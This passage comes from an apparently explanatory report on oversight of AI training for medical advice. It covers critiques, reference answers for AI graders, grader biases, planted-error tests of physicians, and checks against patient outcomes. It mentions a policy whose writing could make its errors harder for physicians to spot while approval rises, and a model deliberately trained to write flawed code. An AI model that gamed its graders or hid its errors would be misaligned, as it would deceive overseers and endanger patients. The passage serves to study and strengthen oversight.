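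Having physicians record a verdict before they see a critique is a sensible precaution, though it won't stop them deferring to the critique. The participants in *Confirmation bias* also committed to an answer first and still moved towards the model's. Recording verdicts first mainly lets the developer see how often the critique changes them, and send the answers whose verdicts changed to a physician who hasn't read the critique.

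### Reference answers

The developer can also give the grader information that the policy doesn't have, such as an expert's solution or instructions for judging a particular question. *Graders should cheat* (Zhou, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) tested this with general-purpose models as graders. On RewardBench, where a grader must pick the answer that people preferred, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 88.1% to 94.4%. On Olympiad mathematics problems, a reference solution raised the correlation between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's verdicts and those of human experts by 0.37, to 0.71.

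A simple program that checked only the final answer reached 0.60 on the same problems, so much of the reference's value probably came from giving the grader that answer. Medical advice often has no single answer to check, and Philipp and colleagues' physicians sometimes disagreed with one another even when they had a reference answer.

Reference answers may have reduced some biases more than others. A preference for longer answers could account for 73% of Gemini's errors without reference answers and 64% with them. A preference for its own answers could account for 43% without them and 45% with them. These percentages are consistent with as few as 30 errors without reference answers and 11 with them, so the changes may be noise. In reinforcement learning, the remaining preference for length would matter more than the preference for its own answers, because a fixed bonus for the grader's own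 model would cancel out of the advantages.

A reference is tied to the question, so unlike a critique, it doesn't go out of date when the policy's answers change. With eight answers per prompt, a 500-step round like those in Ye and Benton's story experiments uses 4,000 prompts if none repeats. At ten minutes per reference, a physician would need about 670 hours to write one for each prompt, but the developer could reuse them in every later round. A mistake in a reference, however, affects the score of every answer to that question.

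### Testing the experts

A developer can plant errors in answers to measure how often physicians miss them. One physician takes safe answers from the current policy and changes a detail in each, for example by removing the warning about bleeding or doubling a dose. Other physicians then review a mix of altered and ordinary answers. They shouldn't know how many errors to expect, because a warning about bad answers, or an unusual share of them, could make the reviewers more careful than usual.

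Repeating the test during training would show whether the policy's writing is making errors harder to spot. Suppose physicians catch 80% of planted errors in early answers and 60% of similar ones in later answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, the developer would need about 80 planted errors at each stage, or 13 hours of one physician's time. If the detection rate falls while approval rises, the developer has reason to doubt that the answers have improved.

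Planted errors may not resemble the ones that training produces. McAleese and colleagues found their inserted bugs harder to catch and more severe than natural ones. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own trained model. Planting errors also can't test for a danger that no physician knows about, because somebody has to know that the altered answer is wrong.

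Patient outcomes can reveal errors that the whole profession shares, but they are slow to arrive and noisy. If one kind of advice led to serious bleeding in 2% of patients and another in 1%, a trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group to detect the difference reliably. It would be unethical to give patients advice that physicians already believe is dangerous, so such trials would suit only questions on which practice is unsettled.

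A cheaper test would use past records. Physicians could judge the advice given to earlier patients without seeing what happened to them, and the developer could check whether patients did worse after advice the physicians had rejected. Sicker patients tend to get different advice and have worse outcomes, so the comparison would have to account for how ill patients were at the start. One bad outcome proves little, but a pattern across thousands of patients could reveal a mistake that no panel of physicians would have found by checking one another's verdicts.
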